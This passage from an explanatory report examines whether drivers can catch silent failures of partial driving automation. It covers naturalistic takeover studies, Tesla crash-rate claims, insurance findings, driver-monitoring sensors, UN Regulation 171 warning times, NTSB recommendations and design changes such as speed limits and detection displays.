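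Koopman also argues that people supervise reliable automation less well, and he expects drivers to relax separately about each thing the car does. A driver whose car has handled a hundred traffic lights but has trouble at exit ramps will watch the ramps and stop worrying about the lights. He therefore considers a car that stops at most traffic lights arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because the driver of the second car knows they must always stop it themselves.

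Whether he is right depends on how often drivers miss failures, as his stop-sign example shows. A car that stops at half of 1,000 signs fails 500 times. If its wary driver misses 1 failure in 1,000, an average of half a failure goes uncaught. A car that stops at 999 signs fails once, so it does worse only if its driver is more likely than not to miss that failure. That is possible, but some unprepared drivers would still brake in time.

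Human-factors researchers describe a similar pattern in which more automation helps people while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The effect concerns how much of a task the machine does, not how reliably it does it.

The driving experiments described earlier are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Drivers in the Leeds simulator took over after every failure, and failures were frequent. On the Volvo test track, 28 percent of drivers hit the obstacle after half an hour of nearly faultless driving. These results make it plausible that drivers would miss 1 surprising failure in 5. But correcting the slow drift in the Leeds experiment is much easier than avoiding an obstacle three seconds ahead, so reliability can't explain the whole difference. A proper test would stage the same failure at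 several levels of reliability. At one failure per 10,000 miles, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year with the system on would encounter one about every ten months, which is far too rare to reproduce in a simulator session.

### Why drivers take over on real roads

Most takeovers in ordinary driving seem to have little to do with failures. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of 47 Subarus in everyday use, done for the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Drivers used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping together for 28,048 miles, about 15 percent of the distance they covered. This Level 2 driving was split into 20,043 spells, averaging 77 seconds and 1.4 miles. A spell ended as soon as either function stopped, so the other was often still running.

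That is about 715 endings per 1,000 miles, compared with the 10 failures in the example above. The following events came shortly before them.

| Event before Level 2 driving ended | Share of endings |
|---|---|
| Driver pressed the accelerator (within 2 seconds) | 70% |
| Driver braked (within 3 seconds) | 17% |
| Car asked the driver to intervene (within 5 seconds) | 11% |
| Car warned that the driver's hands were off the wheel (within 5 seconds) | 3% |

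Pressing the accelerator does not help when a car has failed to brake for an obstacle. Most drivers who pressed it probably wanted to go faster, although some may have been correcting a car that slowed down for no reason. The drivers who braked include any whose car failed to slow for traffic, but also those who were about to leave the motorway. Data on warnings were missing for 23 percent of the endings, so the true shares in the last two rows may be somewhat higher.

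Perez and colleagues recorded no sharp steering before any of the 20,043 endings. This is surprising because about half of the endings came within ten seconds of a bend. The measure may have missed some steering.

None of the 47 cars crashed, but this is no evidence that the system is safe. Tesla estimates that American drivers average one serious collision every 660,000 miles. At that rate, the chance of a serious collision in the 28,048 miles driven is about 4 percent.

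Perez and colleagues also summarise a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study in which Tesla drivers were responsible for 18,800 of 18,938 Autopilot disengagements. About every 9 miles of Autopilot driving, the MIT researchers found a "tricky situation", which could have led to damage or injury if the driver had not attended to it. This suggests that drivers did need to supervise the car. But the researchers were judging what could have happened, and a tricky situation is not necessarily a failure of the car.

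### What Tesla users say

Interviews can reveal why drivers took over, which pedal data cannot. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and an early version of Full Self-Driving. Some took over because the car steered erratically, moved towards adjacent traffic or ran a red light. Others took over because the car was taking the wrong route, a passenger was uncomfortable, they felt embarrassed in front of other drivers, or they simply enjoyed driving.

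Many interviewees took over because they expected the car to fail, and these takeovers are difficult to classify even with perfect records. If a driver brakes for a queue before the car would normally have started to slow, nobody can know whether the car would have stopped. Analysts who count the takeover as a caught failure may make the system look worse than it is, but they may miss a real weakness if they put it down to comfort.

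New software can also change the takeover rate for reasons unrelated to its quality. Some users tested the limits of a new release, and others stopped using the system for a while because of bugs. Suppose drivers take over 5 times in 1,000 motorway miles and 20 times in 200 town miles, which is about 21 takeovers per 1,000 miles overall. If they get frustrated and stop using the system in town, the rate drops to 5 per 1,000 miles even though the car hasn't changed.

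The interviewees were mostly men, recruited from online communities, and 30 percent were engineers. They probably notice and remember more about their cars than other owners do. The interviews show the range of reasons for taking over, but not how common each reason is on the road.

### Fewer interventions as a sign of satisfaction

A fall in takeovers can be a good sign if the car has learned what its driver likes. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), a team led by Porsche engineers, tested this with 43 people in a simulator in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They used a Level 1 function that sets the car's speed from a map of bends and speed limits. When a driver pressed a pedal, the software recorded the place and adjusted its speed there on the next drive. It began the change up to three seconds' travel before the point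 where the driver had, because people react late, and used the average of its own speed and the driver's, because people overcorrect.

Drivers intervened significantly less often with the learning version and were significantly more satisfied. Treating the drop as an improvement is reasonable here, because the system could handle everything on the simulated route. With no failures to catch, only the last term of the formula could fall. On a real road, the software would first have to distinguish corrections that reflect personal preference from those that fix dangerous mistakes. Schwager and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural networks did this.

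If drivers no longer took over for comfort, the remaining takeovers would also be a better guide to failures. But a driver who no longer needs to adjust the speed has one less reason to stay involved. The experiment tested satisfaction and how often drivers intervened, so it doesn't settle whether they would still catch a failure.

### Insurance claims and police reports

Crashes are a more direct measure of safety than takeovers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), studied whether partial automation prevents crashes in Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that it does (IIHS, 2024).

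HLDI compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Among Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8 percent lower with forward-collision warning and AEB. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with AEB and collision warning had 13 percent fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25 percent fewer. Adding BMW's Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

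Insurance claims don't show whether the system was on, so an effect can easily go unnoticed. The Subaru drivers used Level 2 for about 15 percent of their miles. If those miles would otherwise be as dangerous as the rest and the system halved crashes while it was on, total crashes would fall by only about 7 percent. The effect on claims would probably be smaller still, because drivers mostly use such systems on motorways, whereas many claims come from low-speed collisions.

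Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at the kinds of police-reported crashes that partial automation could plausibly prevent. Compared with Nissan Rogues without crash-avoidance features, Rogues with automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control ran into the back of other vehicles 54 percent less often, and those with ProPILOT Assist 62 percent less often. This means the ProPILOT cars had about 17 percent fewer of these crashes than the cars with only emergency braking and adaptive cruise control.

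ProPILOT may not be the cause of the apparent gain, which was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when the car is following another. Cicchino also found that the differences were greatest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights, which may explain part of the gain. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane. She could not test rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had more advanced emergency braking.

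This problem with AEB affects any comparison between equipment packages. HLDI (2025) analysed Mazdas with increasingly complete bundles of safety features, and claims generally fell as the bundles grew. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, the most noticeable extra reductions came with AEB that detects pedestrians and AEB that works in reverse. A study that compared expensive cars with basic ones could easily attribute to lane centring a reduction that was due to better AEB.

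Nobody has shown a safety benefit from partial automation in the cars studied, which date from 2013 to 2019. Newer systems may do better or worse. IIHS's president calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", which goes slightly further than the evidence.

### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla can publish crash rates for driving with its system on, which insurers cannot, because it knows when the system is on and how far its cars have travelled. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's figures for North America as of October 2026. In twelve months, drivers covered 9.48 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on and had 1,579 major collisions, in which an air bag or another restraint deployed. Tesla's headline claim is that this rate is nine times better than the American average, and its table shows how it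 got that number.

| Group | Miles per major collision | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated US average | 660,000 | |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 846,000 | 1.3 times as far |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,000 | 2.4 times as far |
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6,006,000 | 3.0 times as far |

The numbers in the last column multiply to about nine. Someone who drives a modern Tesla manually already goes three times as far between major collisions as the average American, so Full Self-Driving can account for at most the remaining factor of three. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman makes a related criticism of an earlier edition of the report, that the American average reflects cars more than 12 years old. He dismisses the claims as marketing.

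The way people count crashes can also change the result. Tesla acknowledges that its American average rests on assumptions about unreported crashes, and cites a federal estimate that 60 percent of damage-only crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that people would, or might, have reported only 22 percent of driverless cars' recorded crashes to the police. Comparing all of those recorded crashes with human drivers' police-reported crashes would have made the driverless cars look more than four times worse than they were.

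The comparison with manually driven Teslas avoids most of these problems, since the cars have similar sensors and both groups have AEB. Road type could still explain some of the remaining gap. Suppose, for illustration, that cars have one major collision per 5 million miles on motorways and one per million elsewhere, with or without Full Self-Driving. If drivers cover 58 percent of their Full Self-Driving miles on motorways but only 30 percent of their manual miles, Full Self-Driving will appear 1.4 times as safe even though it prevents no crashes.

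Tesla has also compared the two groups separately by type of road. Its *Article 39*, evidence compiled for regulatory exemption requests, reports major collision rates 40 to 69 percent lower with Full Self-Driving across all road types. This comparison is more persuasive, but it is still the company's own. The same document reports 74 to 84 percent fewer AEB activations. That could mean the car gets into fewer emergencies, but AEB also doesn't activate when it fails to detect an obstacle.

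Figures from Australia and New Zealand point the same way. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports 40 percent fewer collisions with the system on than in manually driven Teslas. The distances imply about 90 collisions with the system on, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 26 to 52 percent. An insurer's discount for users, which the site cites as confirmation, could exist because careful people buy the system, whether or not it makes them safer.

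EVWire reports that Teslas in five European countries had no motorway collisions in 26 million miles with the system on, and 88 in 267 million miles of manual driving. At the manual rate, they would have had about 9 collisions in 26 million miles, so luck is a poor explanation for their having none.

Crash counts without mileage are less useful. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, but a growing fleet can have a record number of crashes without becoming more dangerous. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentator's analysis of federal reports, argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. Part of the reason may be that non-motorway driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of Full Self-Driving miles within a year. With the invented crash rates above, that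 shift alone would raise crashes per mile by about 10 percent.

The driver's choice of when to use the system is the hardest thing to correct for. If drivers use it less in difficult conditions, as the Utah commuters did, more of the difficult miles are counted as manual driving. Takeovers have the same effect on a smaller scale. Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash. If a driver takes over before a confusing junction and crashes there ten seconds later, the crash is therefore counted under manual driving.

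A trial that, like the Utah study, assigned manual days at random could measure crashes if it were large enough. It would need roughly 100 million miles in each group to detect a halving of major collisions with reasonable confidence. Tesla's customers drive that many miles with Full Self-Driving in about four days.

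## How well can the car check its driver, and what do the rules require?

A driver monitoring system checks whether the driver of a Level 2 car is in a position to notice failures that the car has not detected and so cannot warn about. It uses sensors in the steering wheel, a camera pointed at the driver's face, or both. These sensors measure what the driver's hands, head and eyes are doing, but not whether the driver has realised that the car ahead is stationary.

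### What the sensors can and cannot measure

Many cars use the torque sensor already in their power steering to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. The sensor measures how hard the driver twists the wheel, so someone whose hands rest lightly on it along a straight road may get a needless warning, while a weight hung on one side of the rim can register as a hand. A touch-sensitive rim responds to contact instead of force, so it is better at detecting light hands. Neither sensor can detect that a driver holding the wheel is reading a phone.

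A camera can check where a driver is looking. It usually sits on the steering column or the dashboard, and infrared light lets it work at night. Its software can most easily estimate head pose, the direction the face is pointing, but this misses a driver who keeps their chin up and lowers only their eyes to a phone in their lap. Tracking gaze, the direction of the eyes, catches this if the camera can see the pupils clearly. Dark sunglasses, a low cap or tape over the lens can block that view.

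Some systems also check the camera image for a phone. This matters when a driver holds one up in front of the windscreen, because head pose and gaze then suggest that the driver is watching the road. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) found that Ford's monitoring could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the same line of sight, such as a phone. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not make rules.

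Even perfect gaze tracking shows only where the eyes point. On the Volvo test track, five drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last 5 seconds and still hit the obstacle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the main international rule for Level 2 cars, acknowledges in its introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", meaning that a driver is not thinking about the driving. A system that compared the driver's gaze with the position of each hazard would not help in many silent failures, because the car may have failed to detect the hazard.

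### Do hands on the wheel speed up the response?

In the Volvo experiments, drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier and crashed no less often than those who did not, probably because a driver can hold the wheel and still wait for the car to act. But with about 30 drivers in each group, the groups were probably too small to detect even a halving of the crash rate.

A larger German project reached a similar conclusion. The engineering company fka and its partners ran four simulator studies, a road test around Munich and a survey of experienced users for *Level 2 hands-off* (2023). They found that hands-free driving did not lengthen intervention times when the car reached its limits, and that hands-free drivers watched the road at least as much as other drivers.

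However, the systems the project compared differed in how they monitored drivers as well as in whether drivers held the wheel. The hands-free systems used a camera to check the driver's gaze, while the others checked the driver's hands. fka's explanation for the result is that the camera may have kept hands-free drivers alert enough to make up for the time they needed to reach the wheel. The project therefore doesn't show what holding the wheel would add in a car that also monitors gaze. The German carmakers' association commissioned the work when Germany did not allow hands-free Level 2 driving, and the team presented its findings to an international group working on the rules, so an independent repeat would be useful.

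Holding the wheel makes little difference to braking, but it should help when the steering fails. In the Leeds study of silent steering failures, drivers already had their hands on the wheel. If a hands-free driver needs another half second to reach it, the average time left at takeover falls from 1.3 to 0.8 seconds on the example motorway bend and from 0.9 to 0.4 seconds on the rural one, which is too late by the researchers' cutoff. This is a good reason to limit hands-free driving to roads with gentle bends.

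### Warning times under UN Regulation 171

Regulation 171 applies in the European Union and other places that have adopted it. It covers Level 2 cars under the name "driver control assistance systems". A carmaker must show an approval authority that its car monitors both the driver's hands and eyes, and the system may switch on only if it can monitor both.

The car must issue a hands-on request when the driver lets go of the wheel and an eyes-on request when the driver looks away. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must strengthen the warnings. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, it must give a direct control alert, which is an instruction to take over immediately. Finally, it must bring itself to a controlled stop. At speeds above 10 km/h, UNECE sets the latest time for each step. The times below are from the original version of the rules, with the distance a car covers at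 75 mph (33.5 metres per second).

| Step | Driver keeps looking away | Distance covered by then | Driver keeps hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 168 m | 5 s, or 10 s if watching the road |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 268 m | 15 s or 20 s |
| Direct control alert | 13 s | 436 m | Not required |
| Controlled stop begins | 18 s | 603 m | 25 s or 30 s |

Carmakers can warn earlier or skip steps. If a carmaker used all the time available, a car with a sleeping driver could travel 603 metres before it began to stop. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would then take another 187 metres.

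Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too, because other drivers may not notice the stationary car in time. UNECE therefore requires systems that can propose or start lane changes to be able to change lanes while stopping on a motorway, and to head for a slower or emergency lane when that is possible and safe.

The system must lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore its warnings. This lockout is required only after the car has started a controlled stop more than once in the same trip, and it can end when the driver restarts the car. A driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car began to stop, switch the system back on and do the same again before being locked out.

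### What a permitted glance costs

At 75 mph, a car travels 33.5 metres for every second that its driver looks away. In the earlier example, an attentive driver could first perceive the closing gap to a stationary car at 142 metres, 4.2 seconds before impact. If the driver looks away just before that and doesn't look back, the car crashes about 0.8 seconds before Regulation 171 requires the first eyes-on request.

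Much shorter glances can cause a crash. By the earlier calculation, looking up one second late cuts the prevention rate from 69 percent to about 7, and looking up half a second late cuts it to 39. After 2 seconds, the car is 75 metres from the obstacle and needs 80 metres to stop.

Repeated short glances add up in a way that a limit on single glances can't catch. Suppose a driver looks at a phone for 2 seconds, at the road for 2 seconds, and so on. This driver never comes near the 5-second limit. If the failure is equally likely to become perceptible at any point in the cycle, the prevention rate drops from 69 percent to about 45. (This assumes that the driver keeps watching the road once they have a chance to notice the problem, and then reacts as quickly as anyone else.)

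UNECE requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose the method. A driver counts as looking at the road again only after watching it for long enough to suit the situation, and for at least 0.2 seconds. In 0.2 seconds, the image of the stationary car at 142 metres grows by only about 5 percent. The fastest average response in the laboratory study of looming was 1.1 seconds, including the key press. A 0.2-second glance could therefore reset the timer without giving the driver a realistic chance to notice the failure.

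A much stricter limit would trigger warnings even when drivers looked away from the road for a second or so for good reason, such as to check their speed. Many would then start ignoring the warnings or look for ways to defeat the camera. The 5-second limit can catch a driver who has stopped supervising altogether, but it does little about ordinary distraction.

Regulation 171 is vaguer about how long the driver needs to correct the system, and gives no general figure. Carmakers must ensure that the effects of the system's actions and failures "remain controllable for the driver", taking into account how long the driver might need to react. A carmaker that assumed a reaction within 1.5 seconds would reach very different conclusions about what is controllable from one that allowed for the Volvo drivers who waited for the car to act.

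### Hands-free driving in Europe

The original regulation had only placeholders for hands-free driving. The first set of amendments lets cars skip hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves, according to *UN R171* (2024), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A United Nations notice (2025) confirms that they took effect on 26 September 2025.

A second set of rules goes further. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises the draft, which strengthens driver monitoring, requires carmakers to report serious incidents to the approval authorities, and covers manoeuvres that the car starts itself away from motorways or during hands-free driving. Governments adopted this set in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). Countries normally have six months to object after formal notification, so it can't take effect before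 December 2026.

The car might start some manoeuvres, such as overtaking, without the driver's approval. The original regulation called for at least 3 seconds' notice, where possible. In studies of announced takeovers, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first input. A driver who is already watching the road should be quicker, but 3 seconds is not long to understand what the car is about to do, check the mirrors and stop the manoeuvre.

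A further proposal from May 2026 would allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. These have at least two lanes, a barrier or other physical separation between opposing traffic, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and no junctions or crossings at road level. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the car would have to ask for hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a road ended. It could also treat a glance at the dashboard as attention to driving for up to 3 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres. Under the original text, looking at the dashboard doesn't count as attention to driving at all.

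Seven seconds' notice looks reasonable for a planned handover, though the UN rule for Level 3 requires at least 10. With 9 seconds' notice, the Volvo drivers who had been free to read took an average of 5.7 seconds to settle their eyes on the road. A supervising driver should need less time, but some drivers are much slower than average.

Not everyone welcomed the changes. At a meeting in January 2026, Norway's representative supported the better monitoring but feared that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car would bring Level 2 too close to full automation. China's representative asked whether anyone had checked that the earlier versions were safe enough before extending them, and Norway raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version adds uses and does not correct safety problems in the previous one, GlobalAutoRegs reports. That explains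 the purpose of the amendments, but it doesn't answer the question about evidence. (China said at the same meeting that it was developing its own national standard.)

The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects that a driver looking at the road may still be thinking about something else. It also complains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026) that no central EU agency monitors crashes involving these systems. This makes it harder to tell whether the new permissions are causing harm. Reports to approval authorities under the second set of amendments may help, but independent researchers would benefit only if the authorities shared the data.

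### The United States relies on crash reports and recalls

US federal law has no performance standard for Level 2 systems, so it has nothing like Regulation 171's limits on looking away. Safety ratings from groups such as IIHS in the United States and Euro NCAP in Europe can give carmakers a commercial reason to do more than the law requires, but carmakers are still allowed to sell cars that score badly.

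NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Carmakers must report serious Level 2 crashes, and the agency can investigate defects and order recalls. But the NTSB points out that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record crash data, so carmakers often lack the information they need to comply with the reporting order.

The lack of a standard also means that a Ford driver using BlueCruise can turn off AEB and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit, or 75 mph on a 55 mph road. By the same calculation as before, that would leave the driver 1.84 seconds instead of 3.2 to start braking for a stationary car and lower the prevention rate from 97 to 69 percent. Regulation 171 requires a car with a Level 2 system to have AEB and forbids the system from suppressing emergency braking. It also prohibits a default speed above the limit, though drivers can still choose a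 higher one.

### What the NTSB wants to change

In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford. They are not binding.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering maximum speeds, overreliance, driver engagement and the use of AEB and speed assistance alongside them |
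| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it must report |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record whether the system was available and on, which alerts it gave and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that warns about accumulated short glances, distinguishes a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and gives alerts soon enough to minimise time spent looking away |
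| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles |
| Ford | Let BlueCruise run in new vehicles only with AEB on, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit |

A limit on single glances misses drivers who alternate between phone and road every 2 seconds. Warnings based on the total time spent looking away from the road would address this, but the recommendation sets no maximum time, so its effect would depend on the number NHTSA chose. Better cameras would not help drivers who see the obstacle and wait for the car to brake. The proposed guidelines are meant to reduce that kind of overreliance, but guidelines are weaker than the requirements the NTSB wants for cameras and data.

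A drunk driver may also look at the road and still respond too slowly. The NTSB listed alcohol among the safety issues in its investigation of the two BlueCruise crashes and repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving.

The board asked for replies within 90 days, by mid-July. Its new recommendations replaced earlier ones from 2017 and 2020. It closed the 2017 recommendations on recording and reporting data from automated systems as "unacceptable action", but rated the response to the 2020 recommendations on driver monitoring standards as acceptable.

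### Sleeping drivers and add-on devices

In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Transportation Secretary to act on drivers who sleep at the wheel of Teslas. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that he cited 43 videos NBC News had identified, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when drivers cover the cabin camera or use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to better ensure that drivers paid attention while using Autopilot.

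The videos only appear to show people asleep, and we can't tell from them how common this is, since people rarely film drivers who are awake. They also don't necessarily show that the monitoring failed, because under Regulation 171 a car could legally carry a sleeping driver for up to 18 seconds before starting to stop, which is longer than many video clips. But a driver who stays asleep much longer than that would be strong evidence of a gap in the monitoring, because closed eyes should be among the easier signs for a camera to detect.

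Later that month, NHTSA opened an investigation into add-on kits from the company Comma, which give existing cars supervised steering and speed control. The kits run openpilot, the software used in many of the real-world takeover recordings described earlier. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that more than 30,000 vehicles have a Comma device. NHTSA knows of five crashes, two of which reportedly killed three people in total. Some of the cars struck stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane.

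When a car uses an add-on device, it is unclear who is responsible for monitoring the driver, because the carmaker did not design the combined system and no federal standard sets how quickly the device must warn a driver who looks away. Poor monitoring has not yet been shown to have caused the reported crashes, since a driver who hits a stopped vehicle may have been looking at a phone or straight at the vehicle. NHTSA would need recordings of both the driver and the road to tell which, and even those might not show why a driver who was watching did not brake.

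## Which design changes give the driver a better chance?

A driver can prevent a crash after a silent failure only if the failure becomes perceptible early enough for the driver to react and the car to respond before impact. Carmakers can allow more time for this, for example by lowering the car's speed, make the failure visible sooner, or keep the driver readier to act. They can also add automatic emergency braking that has its own sensor and doesn't rely on the driver. Researchers can calculate the benefit of a lower speed, but they have to test displays and steering arrangements on people, and few such trials have involved silent failures.

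### Driving more slowly

Combining the looming formula with the stopping calculation gives the longest delay a driver can afford at any speed:

longest delay = √(W/θv) − v/2a

W is the width of the stationary vehicle, θ the perception threshold, v the speed and a the braking rate. The square root is the time to collision when the driver notices the vehicle, and v/2a is the part of that time needed for braking. Higher speed leaves the driver less time because it shrinks the square root and increases the braking term.

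The formula can also be solved for the highest speed at which a given driver can still stop. The table assumes a car that is 1.8 metres wide and brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Perception threshold (radians per second) | Reaction delay | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.5 s | 130 km/h |
| 0.003 | 2.5 s | 104 km/h |
| 0.003 | 3.5 s | 82 km/h |
| 0.006 | 2.5 s | 71 km/h |

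If delays are spread as assumed earlier, with a median of 1.5 seconds, half of drivers would stop in time at 130 km/h, the proposed European limit for hands-free driving. That share would rise to 90 percent at 104 km/h and 98 percent at 82 km/h.

A single speed limit for all conditions would be crude, because the speed from which a driver can stop in time depends on the road surface and the obstacle. If a wet road cut braking to 4 metres per second squared, a driver with a threshold of 0.003 and a delay of 2.5 seconds could stop in time from at most 79 km/h. On a dry road, the same driver could stop for a stationary motorcycle 0.8 metres wide from at most 66 km/h. A car can measure rain and darkness, so it could lower its maximum speed when they make failures harder to catch.

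The main drawback is that the slower car obstructs other traffic. If it is doing 80 km/h, traffic at 120 km/h approaches it 11 metres per second faster than it is moving, which creates a new hazard behind it. Many owners would also switch the system off and drive faster themselves. That isn't necessarily worse, since they would then be steering and braking, but it would defeat the purpose of buying the system.

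### Limiting how sharply the car can steer

A car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 0.9 metres per second squared, to follow a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres at 30 metres per second. A carmaker could cap the system's sideways acceleration at that level. If a fault then applied the full amount on a straight road, a car 0.9 metres from the lane line would reach it in 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for an uncapped swerve at 3 metres per second squared.

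The carmaker could also limit how quickly the steering builds up. If the sideways acceleration can grow by only 0.3 metres per second squared each second, the faulty car takes 2.6 seconds to reach the line, 1.2 seconds longer than with the cap alone. But most of that extra time passes before the car has drifted 0.3 metres. If the driver notices the drift at that point, the time left before the car reaches the line rises only from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds.

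This steering limit would make the car clumsier. It would need 3 seconds, or 90 metres of road, to build up the steering for the bend, and it could not swerve around obstacles. Such limits are worth having against violent faults, provided they still work when the rest of the system has failed, but they do little to help a driver catch a gentle fault.

### Limiting where the system works

A carmaker can avoid some failures by letting the system run only where it works well. The mapped motorways where BlueCruise allows hands-free driving, for example, have no stop signs for the system to miss. The car should enforce such limits itself, as Koopman recommends.

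Every boundary adds a handover, though. The Subaru drivers described earlier already averaged only 1.4 miles of Level 2 driving at a time. A system that also cut out for every stretch of roadworks would interrupt them more often, and they might stop paying attention to its messages. Drivers may also conclude that the car can handle anything on the roads where the system works.

### How safety standards count on the driver

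ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm (controllability). Under the standard's guidance, a hazard is "simply controllable" (C1) if at least 99 percent of people can avoid harm, "normally controllable" (C2) if at least 90 percent can, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3) if fewer than 90 percent can.

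The rating determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the part, on a scale from A to D, with D the strictest. For a fault that could kill people in an everyday driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D. A carmaker that overestimates how well drivers can handle the fault can therefore end up with a part that is more likely to fail.

Controllability is close to what this report calls the prevention rate. Some of the earlier results would fall into these classes:

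| Situation | Share who succeed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Steering failure, 2 seconds to the lane edge, driver watching closely | 98.7% | C2 |
| Same failure, driver also doing a listening task | 95.6% | C2 |
| Obstacle on the Volvo test track | 72% | C3 |
| Stationary car at 75 mph, calculated | 69% | C3 |
| Steering failure on a motorway bend, with one second added for surprise | under 25% | C3 |

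The match is approximate, because leaving a lane doesn't always hurt anyone and the Volvo obstacle was not an electronic fault. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Still, the table shows how much the class depends on the driver engineers assume. ISO 26262 assumes someone who is fit to drive and takes due care, though engineers should also consider foreseeable misuse. One second of surprise is enough to move a steering failure from "normally controllable" to the worst class.

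Tests can also easily overstate how well drivers cope. The guidance describes trials with 20 people. Even if all 20 succeed, the true share of drivers who can cope could be as low as about 86 percent. Showing that 99 percent can cope would take about 300 people, all of whom would have to be taken by surprise and succeed.

### Displaying what the car has detected

A display could reveal a mistake that the car has not detected. If the car drew a box round every vehicle it had detected, a driver could notice that the stationary car ahead had no box. In the 75 mph example, the car should begin braking at 187 metres, but looming does not reach the threshold until 142 metres. A driver who realised at 187 metres that something was wrong would have 3.2 seconds to start braking instead of 1.84, and the prevention rate would rise from 69 to 97 percent. A display could not do better in this example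 unless it alerted the driver before the failure began, and even this result depends on the driver noticing the missing box.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested two displays, both overlaid on the view of the road, with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator in Guangzhou. One group saw coloured boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds and a shaded area showing its stopping distance. A third group saw both displays and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

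Each driver faced six silent failures on a city route, in situations such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In each failure, the box was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the published results, or 85 percent.

The type of display made no significant difference to whether drivers took over, but visibility affected when they did. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

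Wang and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect benefit. Drivers with any of the displays rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. Drivers gave these ratings after each event, which weakens the evidence because a successful takeover could itself lead them to rate their awareness higher. The Sydney experiment described earlier also showed that such ratings can match drivers' reactions poorly.

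The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because the researchers estimated that it had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. It also could not measure the prevention rate, because the simulator paused once the driver took over. A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel by 10 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way before the collision. On average, drivers did this 1.1 seconds before impact, though that figure may count missed failures as zero. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, roughly the distance it covers in one second at 50 km/h, so some of the takeovers counted as successful might have ended in a crash.

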